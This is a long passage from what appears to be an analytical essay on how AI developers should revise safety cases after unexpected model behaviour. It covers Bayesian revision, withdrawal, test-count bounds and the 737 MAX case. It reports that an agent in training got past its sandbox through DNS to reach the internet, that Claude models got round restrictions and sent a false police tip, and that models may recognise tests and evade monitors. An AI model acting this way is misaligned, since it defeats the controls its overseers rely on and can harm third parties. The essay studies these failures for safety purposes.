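If the board's limit is 1 in 10,000 a year, the developer with a 5% doubt was within it before the note and is now more than eight times over. The developer with a 20% doubt should not have released the agent. The developer with a 0.1% doubt is just inside the limit and may carry on, but only because it was so confident beforehand. A weakness of graded revision is that it treats an overconfident developer more leniently than a careful one, unless someone checks whether the confidence was justified.

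The table also shows that, even before anything had happened, almost all the risk came from the possibility that the developer's theory was wrong. The theory implied a risk of 1 in a million, but a 5% chance that it was wrong made the total about fifty times higher. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) makes this point about catastrophic risks in general. When an expert calculates the probability of a disaster, the result is the probability given that the calculation is sound. The underlying theory may be flawed, the expert may have represented the problem badly, or the arithmetic may contain a mistake. If the chance of such a flaw is far greater than the calculated probability, the calculated probability is suspect.

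Their test case is the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared might create a dangerous black hole. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) notes that physicists had not published any odds for this, but that one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, gave probabilities below 1 in 10^40 in a conference talk. Suppose the physics behind this figure had a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, and that even then the chance of disaster was one in a million. The total risk would be 1 in 10^12, which is still reassuring but is 10^28 times Mangano's figure. Nearly all of that risk would come from the possibility that the physics was wrong, and a more refined calculation within the same theory would not reduce it.

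A flaw in the safety argument does not make disaster likely. Engineers have given bad arguments for the safety of machines that were safe. A developer needs some estimate of both the chance that the argument fails and the chance of harm if it does, because what matters is their product.

This changes which repairs are worth making. If the coding agent's developer improves a safeguard so that the risk of harm under its own theory falls from 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million, the total risk barely changes, because that part was already negligible. A safeguard that also works against an agent looking for loopholes can reduce the total far more. If the developer requires a person to approve every action on a customer's live systems, and this cuts the risk under the rival theory from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, the total risk after the note falls from 0.00084 to 0.000084. That is back within the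 board's limit, even though the developer still thinks it 84% likely that the agent breaks rules on purpose. Graded revision therefore doesn't always lead the developer to use the system less.

### Theories that nobody has thought of

The calculation so far compared only two theories, but real surprises tend to bring up others that the developer had dismissed or never considered. The American physicist E. T. Jaynes gave a standard treatment of this in his textbook *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science* (2003), where he called the return of a dismissed theory the resurrection of a dead hypothesis. In his example, ten of a factory's eleven machines make one bad part in six, and the other makes one in three. An inspector draws parts from an unlabelled box to find out which kind of machine filled it. There is also a one-in-a-million chance that the machine was broken and made 99% bad parts,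 which an inspector would normally ignore. But if every part drawn is bad, the probability that the machine was broken rises to 37% after ten parts and more than 99% after fifteen.

An unlikely theory that becomes probable after a surprise need not be the alarming one. Jaynes also discussed card-guessing experiments whose results were far too good for chance. He argued that the results had mainly raised the probability of fraud or error, which most readers had considered much more likely than telepathy from the start. The coding agent's note could have a similarly dull origin. Suppose the developer had given a 1% probability to somebody planting text in customers' files that tells AI agents to leave such notes, and that a note would then turn up in half of all months. If the developer had given 5% to deliberate rule-breaking and 94% to its own theory, the note would leave planted text and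 deliberate rule-breaking at 46% each and the developer's theory at 9%. If the developer had not considered planted text, the probability of deliberate rule-breaking would be nearly twice as high, and its own theory would be at 16%.

The main objection to graded revision is that its result depends on a guess about theories nobody has thought of. A sensible developer keeps some probability for an unknown theory, and after a strange event this is often the rival that seems most plausible. But the rule requires the probability of the event under that theory, and a theory without content doesn't provide one. Suppose the developer reserves 5% for the unknown theory, and the event had a probability of 0.001 under the known ones. If the event is also given a probability of 0.001 under the unknown theory, that theory stays at 5%. At 0.01 it rises to 34%, at 0.1 to 84% and at 0.5 to 96%. The developer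 has no way of choosing between these values, and doesn't know how much harm the unknown theory implies either.

Part of the answer is that no theory can give an event a probability above 1. If the developer's theory gave the note a probability of 0.001, the Bayes factor in favour of any rival is at most 1,000. A developer that had reserved 5% of its probability for unknown theories can therefore end up with at most 98% on them, and one that had reserved 0.1% with at most 50%. This limit depends only on the developer's prediction and its prior doubt. It is loose, though, because only a theory tailored to the note would have made it certain.

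Another reply is to report a range instead of a single figure, and to see whether the decision changes within it. Suppose the developer can say only that the rival's prior probability was between 1% and 10%, and that the note is between 10 and 1,000 times more probable under it. The rival's probability after the note is then between 9% and 99%. With a risk of 1 in 1,000 under the rival, the total risk is between 0.9 and 9.9 in 10,000, and nearly all of that range is above the board's limit of 1 in 10,000. The board can act on this without settling which figure is right. If the limit had been 5 in 10,000, it would have fallen near the middle of the range, and the board would have had to find out more or choose on other grounds.

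Objections to invented numbers apply well beyond AI. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares the situation with that of the engineers who warned about the space shuttle *Challenger* before it was lost in 1986, who also had no large statistical trials to draw on. People who manage risks routinely use imprecise, disputed estimates based on experts' qualitative judgement, and they have to, because doing nothing also has consequences. This supports using rough probabilities, but the *Challenger* engineers had a particular fault in mind, so the comparison does not make an estimate for an unknown theory any less arbitrary.

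The essay also considers "Pascal's mugging", the problem that an imagined harm, however improbable, can justify forbidding almost anything if it is large enough. Unknown theories are open to this problem because a critic can attach any harm to them. The essay answers that, for AI, the probabilities of disaster that people claim are far from tiny. This answer works for the coding agent's rival theory, which has a probability of 84%. It helps less with a theory that has no content and a probability of one in a billion, where the developer has to decide how improbable a theory must be before it can be ignored.

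Another weakness of ranges is that they widen when multiplied together, as an estimate from Anthropic shows. In its risk report of August 2026, the company estimated the probability that somebody creates and uses a new biological weapon much worse than Covid-19. As thezvi (2026) relays the reasoning in *Anthropic Risk Report*, each capable group has a 1–10% chance of trying, each attempt has a 1–10% chance of success, and a finished weapon has a 5–20% chance per decade of being used, on purpose or by accident. Multiplying the low ends and the high ends gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 per decade for one group. With about ten such groups, this becomes 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50, which matches the estimates that thezvi cites.

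The company doesn't claim much precision, since the high end of its range is 400 times the low end. But thezvi thinks even the high end is too low, given how often states have run such programmes and how often accidents have happened. He also warns against treating the top of a range as a safe upper limit when the whole argument is uncertain. The range allows for error in each of the three steps, but not for the possibility that they are the wrong steps, which is the kind of error that concerns Ord and colleagues.

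### Attaching probabilities to the claims

To revise a whole safety case in this way, a developer has to assign a probability to each part of the argument and combine the probabilities. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, on a small part of a safety case for the claim that an AI system does not give attackers dangerous help with hacking. They used Assurance 2.0, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's method for building and checking safety cases.

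They first distinguish two probabilities that are easy to confuse. One is part of the claim itself, such as "the monitor catches 99% of unauthorised actions". The other is the confidence that the argument for the claim is good. They compare this to a weather forecaster who predicts sunshine tomorrow and whose forecasts of sunshine have been right 95% of the time. The forecast is about the weather, while the 95% measures the reliability of the forecaster's methods.

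A developer can therefore respond to a surprise by changing either number. It could keep the claim that the monitor catches 99% but report less confidence in it, or lower the claim to 95% and keep the same confidence. Barrett and colleagues describe the same choice for a developer writing its first safety case, where it can make a strong claim with less confidence or a weaker one with more.

They calculated that 95% confidence in the overall claim requires 99.3% confidence in each of their fragment's seven components, because all seven have to hold. They got the same figure by multiplying the seven probabilities and by adding up the doubt about each component. They expect such confidence to be very hard to achieve, especially where a component depends on a judgement about the future, and harder still for a complete safety case with many more components.

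By their arithmetic, if an incident lowers confidence in one of the seven components from 99.3% to 80% and leaves the others unchanged, confidence in the overall claim drops from 95% to about 77%. Because every component has to hold, confidence in the overall claim can't be higher than confidence in the weakest component, so a developer can't raise it above 80% by gathering more evidence for the other six.

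For the most serious harms, 95% confidence is far too low. If the objective were Buhl and colleagues' one in ten million per year, and the chance of a catastrophe were 1 in 1,000 whenever the argument was wrong, the developer would need to be 99.99% sure of its argument. If the remaining doubt were split evenly across seven components, each could have only about a 1 in 70,000 chance of being wrong. No AI developer has a method for establishing its confidence that precisely, and Barrett and colleagues call it an open question whether practical methods will ever reach the levels that catastrophic harms require.

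They note that their result depends on the structure of the argument and assumes that its components are independent. Confidence may be higher when several different arguments support the same claim. If two arguments each have a 10% chance of failing, and they don't fail for the same reason, the chance that both fail is only 1%.

Barrett and colleagues propose estimating the individual probabilities with a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates and then reconsider them after seeing one another's answers. In their version, language models replace the experts. Other people can repeat the procedure and inspect the reasoning, which they can't easily do with an expert's private judgement. But a repeatable estimate can still be inaccurate. A weather forecaster's 95% is based on a long record of forecasts and outcomes, and safety cases have no comparable record, whether people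 or language models supply the numbers. If all the "experts" are copies of one language model, they may also all make the same mistake.

The paper is fairly modest about the numbers, which were hard to produce, but it concludes that producing them still improves the safety case because it forces the developer to look for doubts and rank them. It suggests ranking defeaters by how much each would lower confidence in the top claim, whether it would break the logic of the argument, how likely it is to stand, and how much work it would take to resolve. A developer facing an unexplained incident can use this ranking to decide the order in which to investigate, and rough estimates are good enough for that.

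### Anthropic's risk report of August 2026

In August 2026, Anthropic moved two of its published ratings by a step each instead of withdrawing the assessment or leaving it unchanged. One of these revisions followed a failure in the company's own procedures, not misbehaviour by an AI system.

The failure concerned classifiers, programs that block conversations in which a model might help someone make a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives the details from the report. Anthropic first released models with these classifiers in May 2025, but until April 2026 the classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside firms had vetted these people, but many of the firms used procedures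 that would not have stopped even an unsophisticated attacker.

The cause was a setting that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the records of what the classifiers would have flagged. The eleven months without an alert were therefore worthless as evidence, with a Bayes factor of 1, because there would have been no alerts whether or not anybody was misusing the models.

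After Anthropic learned of the gap, it had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, search everything people had typed during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts, of which 757 came from the company's own staff and 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to make the models misbehave. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 from the exercises. They found a handful of conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world danger, partly because most of the conversations were short. The search is fairly good evidence for this, though its strength depends on how much Sonnet 5 missed.

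Even so, the company raised its rating of the risk from chemical and biological weapons. The rating was "very low" in February and, according to the French technology site Clubic, "low but not negligible" in August. The Next Web reports that Anthropic also retroactively raised the February rating to "low", because the earlier assessment had not considered the contractor platforms. The company added that the discovery pointed to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

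That inference is sound, and a calculation with an uncertain gap rate shows roughly how large the effect is. Suppose a developer has 25 routes by which people reach its models and thinks each has a 1 in 100 chance of lacking a safeguard, with its uncertainty about that rate described by Beta(1, 99). The chance of at least one gap among any 20 of the routes is then 17%. The developer checks the other five and finds a gap in one. Its distribution becomes Beta(2, 103), and the chance of a gap somewhere among the 20 unchecked routes rises to 30%. The developer can lower that figure only by checking those routes, not by closing the gap it found or learning that nobody exploited it.

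The other revised rating did concern AI behaviour. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing "increased uncertainty" after companies disclosed incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The Next Web quotes Anthropic as saying that its arguments "likely still support" the lower rating, and describes the change as a response to uncertainty rather than new evidence. On the graded view, the two are hard to separate. If the disclosures made Anthropic less certain, they were evidence, and its arguments supported the lower rating less strongly than before.

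Anthropic had an instance of Claude with access to internal documents review this part of the report, and Claude described the decision as "genuinely contested inside the company". Clubic reports that Claude traced the rise mainly to incidents with other developers' systems. Anthropic thought this slightly overstated their role, because some of the uncertainty came from its own systems. Incidents at another company count as evidence to the extent that both companies train their models in similar ways and might be wrong for the same reasons.

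In thezvi's view the change was right but probably too small. He is inclined to rate the risk "medium", and says he would rate it "low" even if he accepted all of Anthropic's claims, because the whole argument might be wrong. Reading the arguments also made him slightly less confident, since he had expected stronger ones. This is a legitimate use of the same rule. If a company with safe models would probably have had better arguments, then weak arguments are evidence against safety.

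It is impossible to check whether one step was proportionate, because the steps have no agreed size. As thezvi notes, no strict definition seems to separate "very low" from "low" or "medium". Anthropic's adjustment was small if "low" means twice the risk of "very low", but large if it means ten times the risk. The company also lowered its confidence in one assessment without any incident to prompt it. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic was less sure of its assessment of an unreleased model than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in what models can do. Again, it gave no figure for how much confidence it had lost.

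## The third view: withdraw the case until it is rebuilt

Local repair and graded revision both let a developer keep using its system while working out how much a surprise matters. On the withdrawal view, the surprise ends the permission based on the safety case. The developer stops the use that the case covered, investigates, and resumes only when it has an argument that would have justified that use in the first place.

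### Why one unanswered doubt can be enough

The case for withdrawal starts from the burden of proof. Buhl and colleagues hold that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. Until a developer has done so, the system counts as unsafe, and defenders of withdrawal think this rule still applies after release. When the coding agent leaves itself a note about getting into a closed folder, the developer has to show that the agent doesn't break rules deliberately, or that the safeguards work even if it does. If the developer can do neither, the system counts as unsafe again, as it did before the developer wrote the safety case.

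Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), two engineers who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, make a stricter argument in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*. They want each step of a safety argument to be deductive, so that if the lower claims are true, the higher claim must be true. They also want the argument to be "indefeasible", meaning that no credible new information would change the judgement. Whoever writes the case has to refute every defeater or openly accept it as a residual risk, and only negligible risks should remain.

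Under this standard, a claim can be probable but unsupported. Suppose the coding agent's developer discovers that its security testers made their 1,000 attempts on an older version of the sandbox than customers use. New versions are usually at least as good as old ones, so the sandbox claim is probably true, and graded revision would lower confidence only a little. But nobody has tested the version customers use. The high probability comes from general experience with software, and the developer wrote a safety case because that experience was not enough.

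Bloomfield and Rushby describe what a finished safety case needs and expect developers to update cases often, but they do not say that a company must stop at every surprise. They also weigh evidence with the logarithm of a Bayes factor, as graded revision does. Because they allow for some residual risks, a developer could call the note a negligible risk and carry on. In practice, the strictness of withdrawal depends on who may accept a doubt as negligible, and on what grounds.

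Engineers can vouch for flight software because they understand how it works, but nobody understands a trained model in that detail. AI developers therefore rely on random tests, robustness checks and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system fail), which Bloomfield and Rushby think deliver "very low confidence". If they are right, confidence starts so low that even a small loss after unexpected behaviour can leave too little to support the safety case.

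The remaining argument for withdrawal is that a pause is temporary, while some of the harms it could prevent are permanent. Bloomfield and Rushby would have a decision-maker ask how much damage a bad decision could do before anybody noticed, and whether anyone could undo it. Whether this favours withdrawal depends on the figures. After the note, the developer that began with a 5% doubt put the probability of serious harm at 0.00084 a year, or about 0.00007 a month. If taking the agent off sale for a month costs $20 million, the pause is worthwhile only if the harm would cost more than about $290 billion, which is far more than a stolen customer database would cost.

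Defenders of withdrawal reply that the note has just cast doubt on the assumptions used to calculate the 0.00007. If the true figure is a hundred times higher, the threshold drops to $2.9 billion. The developer also pays for the pause, while other people would suffer much of the harm. These are good replies, but they support withdrawal only for systems that could do a great deal of damage.

### How many clean sessions a rebuilt case needs

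Suppose the developer retrains the coding agent after finding the note, so that the permission claim (an unauthorised attempt in at most 1 task in 10,000) needs fresh evidence. The developer runs *n* independent sessions of one task each and sees no attempt. If the true rate were *p*, the probability of such a clean run would be (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

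(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

Any higher rate would have made the clean run less likely still. To claim 1 in 10,000, the developer therefore needs about 30,000 clean sessions. If one session contains an attempt, it has to include that possibility in the sum:

(1 − *p*)^*n* + *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1) = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 4.74 ÷ *n*

The number of sessions required rises to about 47,400 if there is one attempt and about 63,000 if there are two. The original evidence, 12 attempts in 200,000 test tasks, gives an upper bound on the attempt rate of just under 1 in 10,000.

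Many agents that satisfy the claim would fail a test that permitted no unauthorised attempts. An agent that makes one attempt in 16,700 sessions, the rate in the original tests, has only a 17% chance of completing 30,000 sessions without one. The developer can avoid this by planning a longer test that permits a few attempts, but it must fix the number of sessions and permitted attempts beforehand. If it keeps testing until the results look good, it can no longer claim 95% confidence.

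Such a test can't directly show the top claim, that an unstopped action happens at most once in a hundred million tasks, because that would take 300 million tasks without one, or thirty years of customers' work. The developer therefore has to rebuild the permission, sandbox and monitor claims separately and multiply their rates again.

### When a fix allows the count to restart

*Some Conservative Stopping Rules for the Operational Testing of Safety-Critical Software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) shows that treating a repaired system as new and repeating the whole test is not always cautious. The paper uses Bayesian rules, but the same is true of the simpler bound above. If the agent fails in session 500, the developer needs 30,000 more clean sessions if it restarts the count, but 46,900 more if it keeps the failure in the count. If the failure comes in session 25,000, restarting is more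 demanding, because keeping the count would require only 22,400 more.

Restarting is the easier test to pass if the failure came within the first 17,400 sessions. An early failure also suggests a poor system, so restarting discards unfavourable evidence when it matters most.

The count can fairly restart if the developer has good reason, apart from the new test results, to believe that the fix removed the cause and introduced no new fault. Later researchers worked out how much that belief is worth. In conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor states only the few beliefs that they can defend, and then assumes the worst about everything else. Strigini and Povyakalo applied this in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (2013) to an assessor who is partly confident that a program contains no fault at all. For a developer that wants the probability of failure in the next session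 to be at most 1 in 10,000, the approach gives these figures:

| Confidence that the fix removed the fault completely | Clean sessions needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 400 |
| 50% | about 2,800 |
| 10% | about 11,000 |

These totals are lower than 30,000 partly because the goal is only to limit the average risk, whereas the earlier bound gives 95% confidence in a maximum rate. The approach also works better for a hole in a sandbox, which engineers can close completely, than for a tendency of the agent, which retraining may only reduce.

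A developer can become overconfident in a system after a fix, even one that certainly improved it, as Littlewood, Salako and colleagues showed in *On reliability assessment when a software-based system is replaced by a thought-to-be-better one* (2020). Suppose an old program was equally likely to be perfect or to fail one run in ten, and a fix reduces the failure rate in the second case to one run in a thousand. The new program then runs 100 times without failing. A developer that started from its beliefs about the old program would put the chance of failure on the next run at about 1 in 380,000. The correct figure is about 1 in 2,100, because 100 runs would almost certainly have exposed the old fault but would probably miss the new one. Similarly, retraining that makes the coding agent's violations rarer can improve the agent while making tests that find no violations less informative.

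Some safety claims can be supported without estimating how often a system misbehaves. Bloomfield and Rushby compare two arguments that a civil nuclear reactor won't explode like a bomb. The first is that the core contains too little fissile material, and the second is that there is plenty of material but it is very unlikely to end up in a dangerous arrangement. They consider the first much stronger. Similarly, if the coding agent's developer physically removes the network connection from its test machines, it can argue that the agent cannot reach the internet from them, however often it tries. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend surrounding a model with guards that engineers can verify, though such a guard helps only with the harm it was built to block.

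### Why a clean count may not carry over to use

All these totals are valid only if the agent treats a test session like a customer's session. If it recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in those, only 3,000 of 30,000 clean sessions are evidence of how it behaves in use, and the upper bound rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. If it recognises every test, the count provides no bound.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that newer models are better at noticing inconsistent tool responses, artificial data and obstacles that seem designed to test them, so a test that looked realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next. The company tries to reduce these cues by having models continue real conversations with identifying details removed. For longer tasks, however, a second language model has to simulate the tools' responses, and its mistakes can reveal that the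 task is a test.

Real use gives better evidence only for the kinds of work that people do. If 27,000 of the coding agent's 30,000 clean sessions were short and customers then switch entirely to long ones, only 3,000 sessions are relevant. OpenAI warns that its staff's use reflects how researchers work and may not represent other settings. It also notes that when a safeguard blocks an action, the company cannot learn what the model would have done without it. A developer that adds a strong safeguard during a withdrawal can therefore collect thousands of harmless sessions and learn little about the agent.

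A session also has to be actually free of violations, and the developer's checks may miss some. If they find only half of all violations, the developer needs about 60,000 apparently clean sessions instead of 30,000. Anthropic's first search for break-ins that occurred during its cybersecurity evaluations missed at least one. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that the company first scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. That scan had missed a separate batch of transcripts, and a wider scan found a fourth incident, from January 2026.

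### The 737 MAX between its two crashes

The best-known example of a fleet that stayed in use after behaving unexpectedly is the Boeing 737 MAX. On 29 October 2018, one operated by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, and flight-control software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down. Nine days later the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for dealing with the fault. Boeing began work on new software.

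In early December the FAA estimated that, without a fix, there would be about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It expected the fleet to grow to about 4,800 aircraft and fly for about 45 years, and it assumed that 99 crews in 100 would handle the fault correctly. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying because it judged that the instructions to pilots made the risk acceptable for the months Boeing needed for the fix.

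The figures make that decision easier to understand. Fifteen crashes in 45 years is one every three years for a fleet of 4,800 aircraft, but fewer than 400 were flying. If the risk was spread evenly, the chance of another crash in the next four or five months was only about 1%. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after the same software activated, and 157 people died. The crew at first followed the instructions and switched off the motor that was pushing the nose down, but could not recover control. The FAA grounded the fleet three days later, after most other regulators had done so, and kept it grounded for 20 months.

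Later inquiries focused on the assumptions behind the aircraft's approval. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alarms would affect pilots' reactions. In 2020 the transportation committee of the House of Representatives blamed Boeing for faulty assumptions and for secrecy towards the regulator, customers and pilots, and blamed the FAA for grossly inadequate oversight. It also criticised the decision to let the MAX keep flying after the first crash. Bloomfield and Rushby call the accidents a typical but "egregious" failure to deal with the hazard of a single faulty sensor.

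The 1% figure therefore depended on a theory that the first crash had already put in doubt. If crews handled the fault much less reliably than the FAA assumed, the true risk was much higher. An AI developer can make the same mistake if it keeps a system in use after unexpected behaviour, assuming that its staff will notice and stop any recurrence.

The comparison has limits. Investigators knew within weeks which software had failed and how, whereas AI developers may never find the cause of an unexpected action. This strengthens the argument for withdrawing an AI system. But the first crash killed 189 people, while most of the surprises that AI companies have disclosed did little damage. A developer can also restrict an AI system within hours, without sending mechanics to hundreds of aircraft, so it has less need to choose between full use and none. Finally, the MAX is famous because the decision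 to keep it flying ended in disaster. Regulators often let aircraft fly with temporary instructions while manufacturers prepare a fix, and those decisions get little attention when no accident follows.

### OpenAI's halt after 20 September 2026

OpenAI paused some training in August, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026), and a later incident led it to stop far more. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* describes the later incident, in which an agent in training had to identify the author of a blog post from clues. It was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it looked for another way to get the answer and found that it could still reach the public internet through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates website names into addresses.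 It used this route to send questions to an outside chatbot. After a test question about the capital of France worked, it sent 18 more, four of which asked for ways to reach the wider web.

An alert reached a human reviewer, but the run did not stop automatically, although OpenAI had expected it to. Staff were unsure whether it should have stopped, and they halted it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI said its safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt.

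OpenAI first stopped the affected run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and all use of those models with tools. It said it would resume only after it had confirmed that the gap was closed and carried out further red-teaming. It decided never to resume training the model involved, even though the training had already penalised the behaviour. The announcement did not cover less capable models. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, which suggests that the halt affected its own work and not its customers'.

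OpenAI closed the DNS gap with two independent layers of blocking, either of which would have stopped the agent. A local repair would have ended there, but the most useful findings came from wider tests. Teams of AI agents tried to break out of the company's research environments and found badly configured services and previously unknown flaws in open-source software, which let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses before it resumed work. It reported that the tests had found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. The tests gave the withdrawal view strong evidence that one failed control can be a sign of others, though OpenAI could have run them without stopping its other work.

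IT之家 reports that the company also dealt with the slow response by building a "Control Room" that can stop a research job's further output within 35 seconds of an instruction. Someone still has to give that instruction. OpenAI's new guidelines, summarised in 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, provide for an automatic pause if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. In September a reviewer acknowledged the alert and the run continued anyway, so that rule alone might not have stopped it.

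Outsiders can't tell how fully OpenAI met its own condition. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had since patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. The condition also didn't specify how much red-teaming would be enough. Eleven days of intensive attacks can provide good evidence about a network's defences, but much less about how often a model would try to get past them.

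### Anthropic's restriction in October

Anthropic responded more narrowly to incidents it made public on 9 October. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* says Claude models exploited basic software flaws to run commands, submitted forms they should not have, and got round restrictions on public data. In one case, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Its instructions prohibited creating accounts or submitting anything destructive, but did not explicitly rule out submitting forms. Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September.

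The company stopped the test process that had produced the tip and said it had restricted some types of internet access for its models during the testing phase of training. It did not announce an end to all live access, and the restriction did not cover customers' use of Claude. The Business Times reports no condition for lifting the restriction.

On the available evidence, the restriction fits the incidents. They came from models acting on real websites during tests, and Anthropic judged that they had minimal real-world impact. A model that cannot reach a police website cannot send a tip through it, whatever the reason for its behaviour. But Anthropic stated no condition for restoring access, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has permanently changed how it tests or will restore access once attention has faded. OpenAI was vague about how much testing it would do, but it at least committed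 to doing some before it resumed.

### Frequent surprises and partial withdrawal

A developer that had to halt after every surprise would have a reason to look less hard for surprises and to keep quiet about any it found. The rule can also be unworkable. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, which ITPro covered, alleges 80 incidents, and a separate eleven-day halt for each would add up to 880 days. Because the rule treats any unanswered defeater as sufficient grounds for a halt, it doesn't help the company decide which of the 80 deserve one.

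Defenders of this view could answer that a developer whose systems surprise it faster than it can rebuild its arguments should not be using those systems. This is persuasive for a system that could cause a catastrophe, but less so for the coding agent, whose customers might switch to a competitor's agent with weaker safeguards. OpenAI made a similar complaint about its September halt. The Greek technology site InfoCom reports that the company said the halt had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it did not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

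A more practical reply is to withdraw only the affected uses. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes an alert system that would automatically pause the affected run. It also reports that when OpenAI discovers a problem that might invalidate a safety case, such as a new security flaw, the company must immediately activate a plan to pause all the training runs concerned. In September the agent had exposed a gap in the network controls, so stopping only its own run would not have shown whether other runs had the same weakness.

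After the coding agent's monitor failed, partial withdrawal could lead to the same one-hour limit on sessions as local repair. The two views differ when nobody knows whether a use is affected. Under local repair, the developer keeps a claim until someone finds a reason to think it is damaged, whereas under partial withdrawal the developer suspends any use the failure might plausibly affect and restores each one after showing that the argument for it still holds. A developer that can't explain the note the agent left for itself might restore sessions in which the agent works on a disposable copy of the customer's files, has no network connection and can leave nothing behind. Sessions on live systems would have to wait, because their safety depends on how the agent behaves.

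## How surprising the behaviour was

Before deciding whether to repair one claim, lower its confidence or withdraw the safety case, a developer has to establish whether anything surprising happened. The usual measure of surprise is the probability, under the theory the developer held before the event, of an outcome at least as bad as the one that occurred.

### Counting failures against an allowed rate

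Suppose a safety case allows one failure per million sessions, and customers run four million sessions. At that rate the developer should expect four failures. If the failures are independent of one another, their number follows a Poisson distribution. Where *m* is the expected number, the probability of exactly *k* failures is:

P(*k*) = *m*^*k* × e^(−*m*) ÷ *k*!

The probability of six or more failures, found by adding the probabilities of six, seven, eight and so on, is about 0.21. A system that exactly met its limit would do that badly in about one period in five, so six failures give the developer no reason to revise anything. The probability of twelve or more failures is about 0.0009, so a developer that sees twelve should doubt the rate.

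The result depends on how the developer counts failures. If one customer's faulty script caused eight of the twelve, there were only five independent events, and the probability of five or more is 0.37. The limit may also be higher than the failure rate the developer expected. If its theory predicted one failure per two million sessions, the developer expected two failures, and the probability of six or more was 0.017. Six failures would then be consistent with the claim but would be evidence against the theory behind it.

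Developers are often unsure of the rate, and the calculation has to allow for that. Suppose the developer's beliefs about the rate follow an exponential distribution with a mean of one per million. Averaged over the possible rates, the probability of at least *k* failures in four million sessions is (4/5)^*k*, which is 7% for twelve failures. This developer should be less surprised, but its safety case was weaker from the start, because the same distribution implies a 37% chance that the true rate exceeds the limit.

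A failure count can also be suspiciously low. If the system fails once per million sessions on average, the probability of seeing no failures in four million sessions is 0.018. The system may be safer than the developer thought, or monitoring may have stopped recording failures, as happened when Anthropic went eleven months without an alert from its contractors' platforms.

### What a failed check shows

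Statisticians call this kind of comparison a predictive check. George Box argued for it in *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (1980) and *An Apology for Ecumenism in Statistics* (1982). He separates estimation (using the data to work out a theory's quantities, assuming the theory is right) from criticism (checking whether the theory could plausibly have produced the data). In his view, Bayes' theorem is enough for estimation, but the calculation doesn't show when the data and the theory conflict.

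In Box's example, an investigator believes that about 20% of trials succeed, as firmly as if 20 earlier trials had shown it, and then runs ten trials. Three successes would be unremarkable, but the probability of a result at least as unlikely as eight successes is 0.0013. If there were eight, combining the belief with the data by Bayes' theorem would still give an estimate of 40%, far from both the 20% the investigator expected and the 80% observed. Box would question the assumptions instead, starting with the initial belief.

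Checking how surprising the behaviour was addresses a weakness of graded revision, which can change an overconfident developer's estimate too little. Suppose a developer has seen 100 failures in 100,000 trials and then sees five in the next 1,000. Its estimate of the failure rate rises only from 0.00100 to 0.00104. But under the earlier estimate, it expected one failure, and the probability of five or more was about 0.004. The check therefore reveals a conflict between the earlier estimate and the new results that is hard to see from the revised estimate alone.

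Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, recommend simulating many sets of data from a statistical theory and comparing them with the real data, often on a graph. In one of their examples, Gelman and a colleague studied what happens when US states redraw their electoral districts, starting from the standard assumption that redrawing shifts the balance between the parties by a constant amount. A graph showed that this assumption didn't fit before they had a theory to replace it. The better theory they then found showed that the main effect was to reduce the advantage of whichever party had one. Gelman and Shalizi point out that physicists similarly knew Newtonian physics had serious problems before anyone had developed relativity or quantum mechanics.

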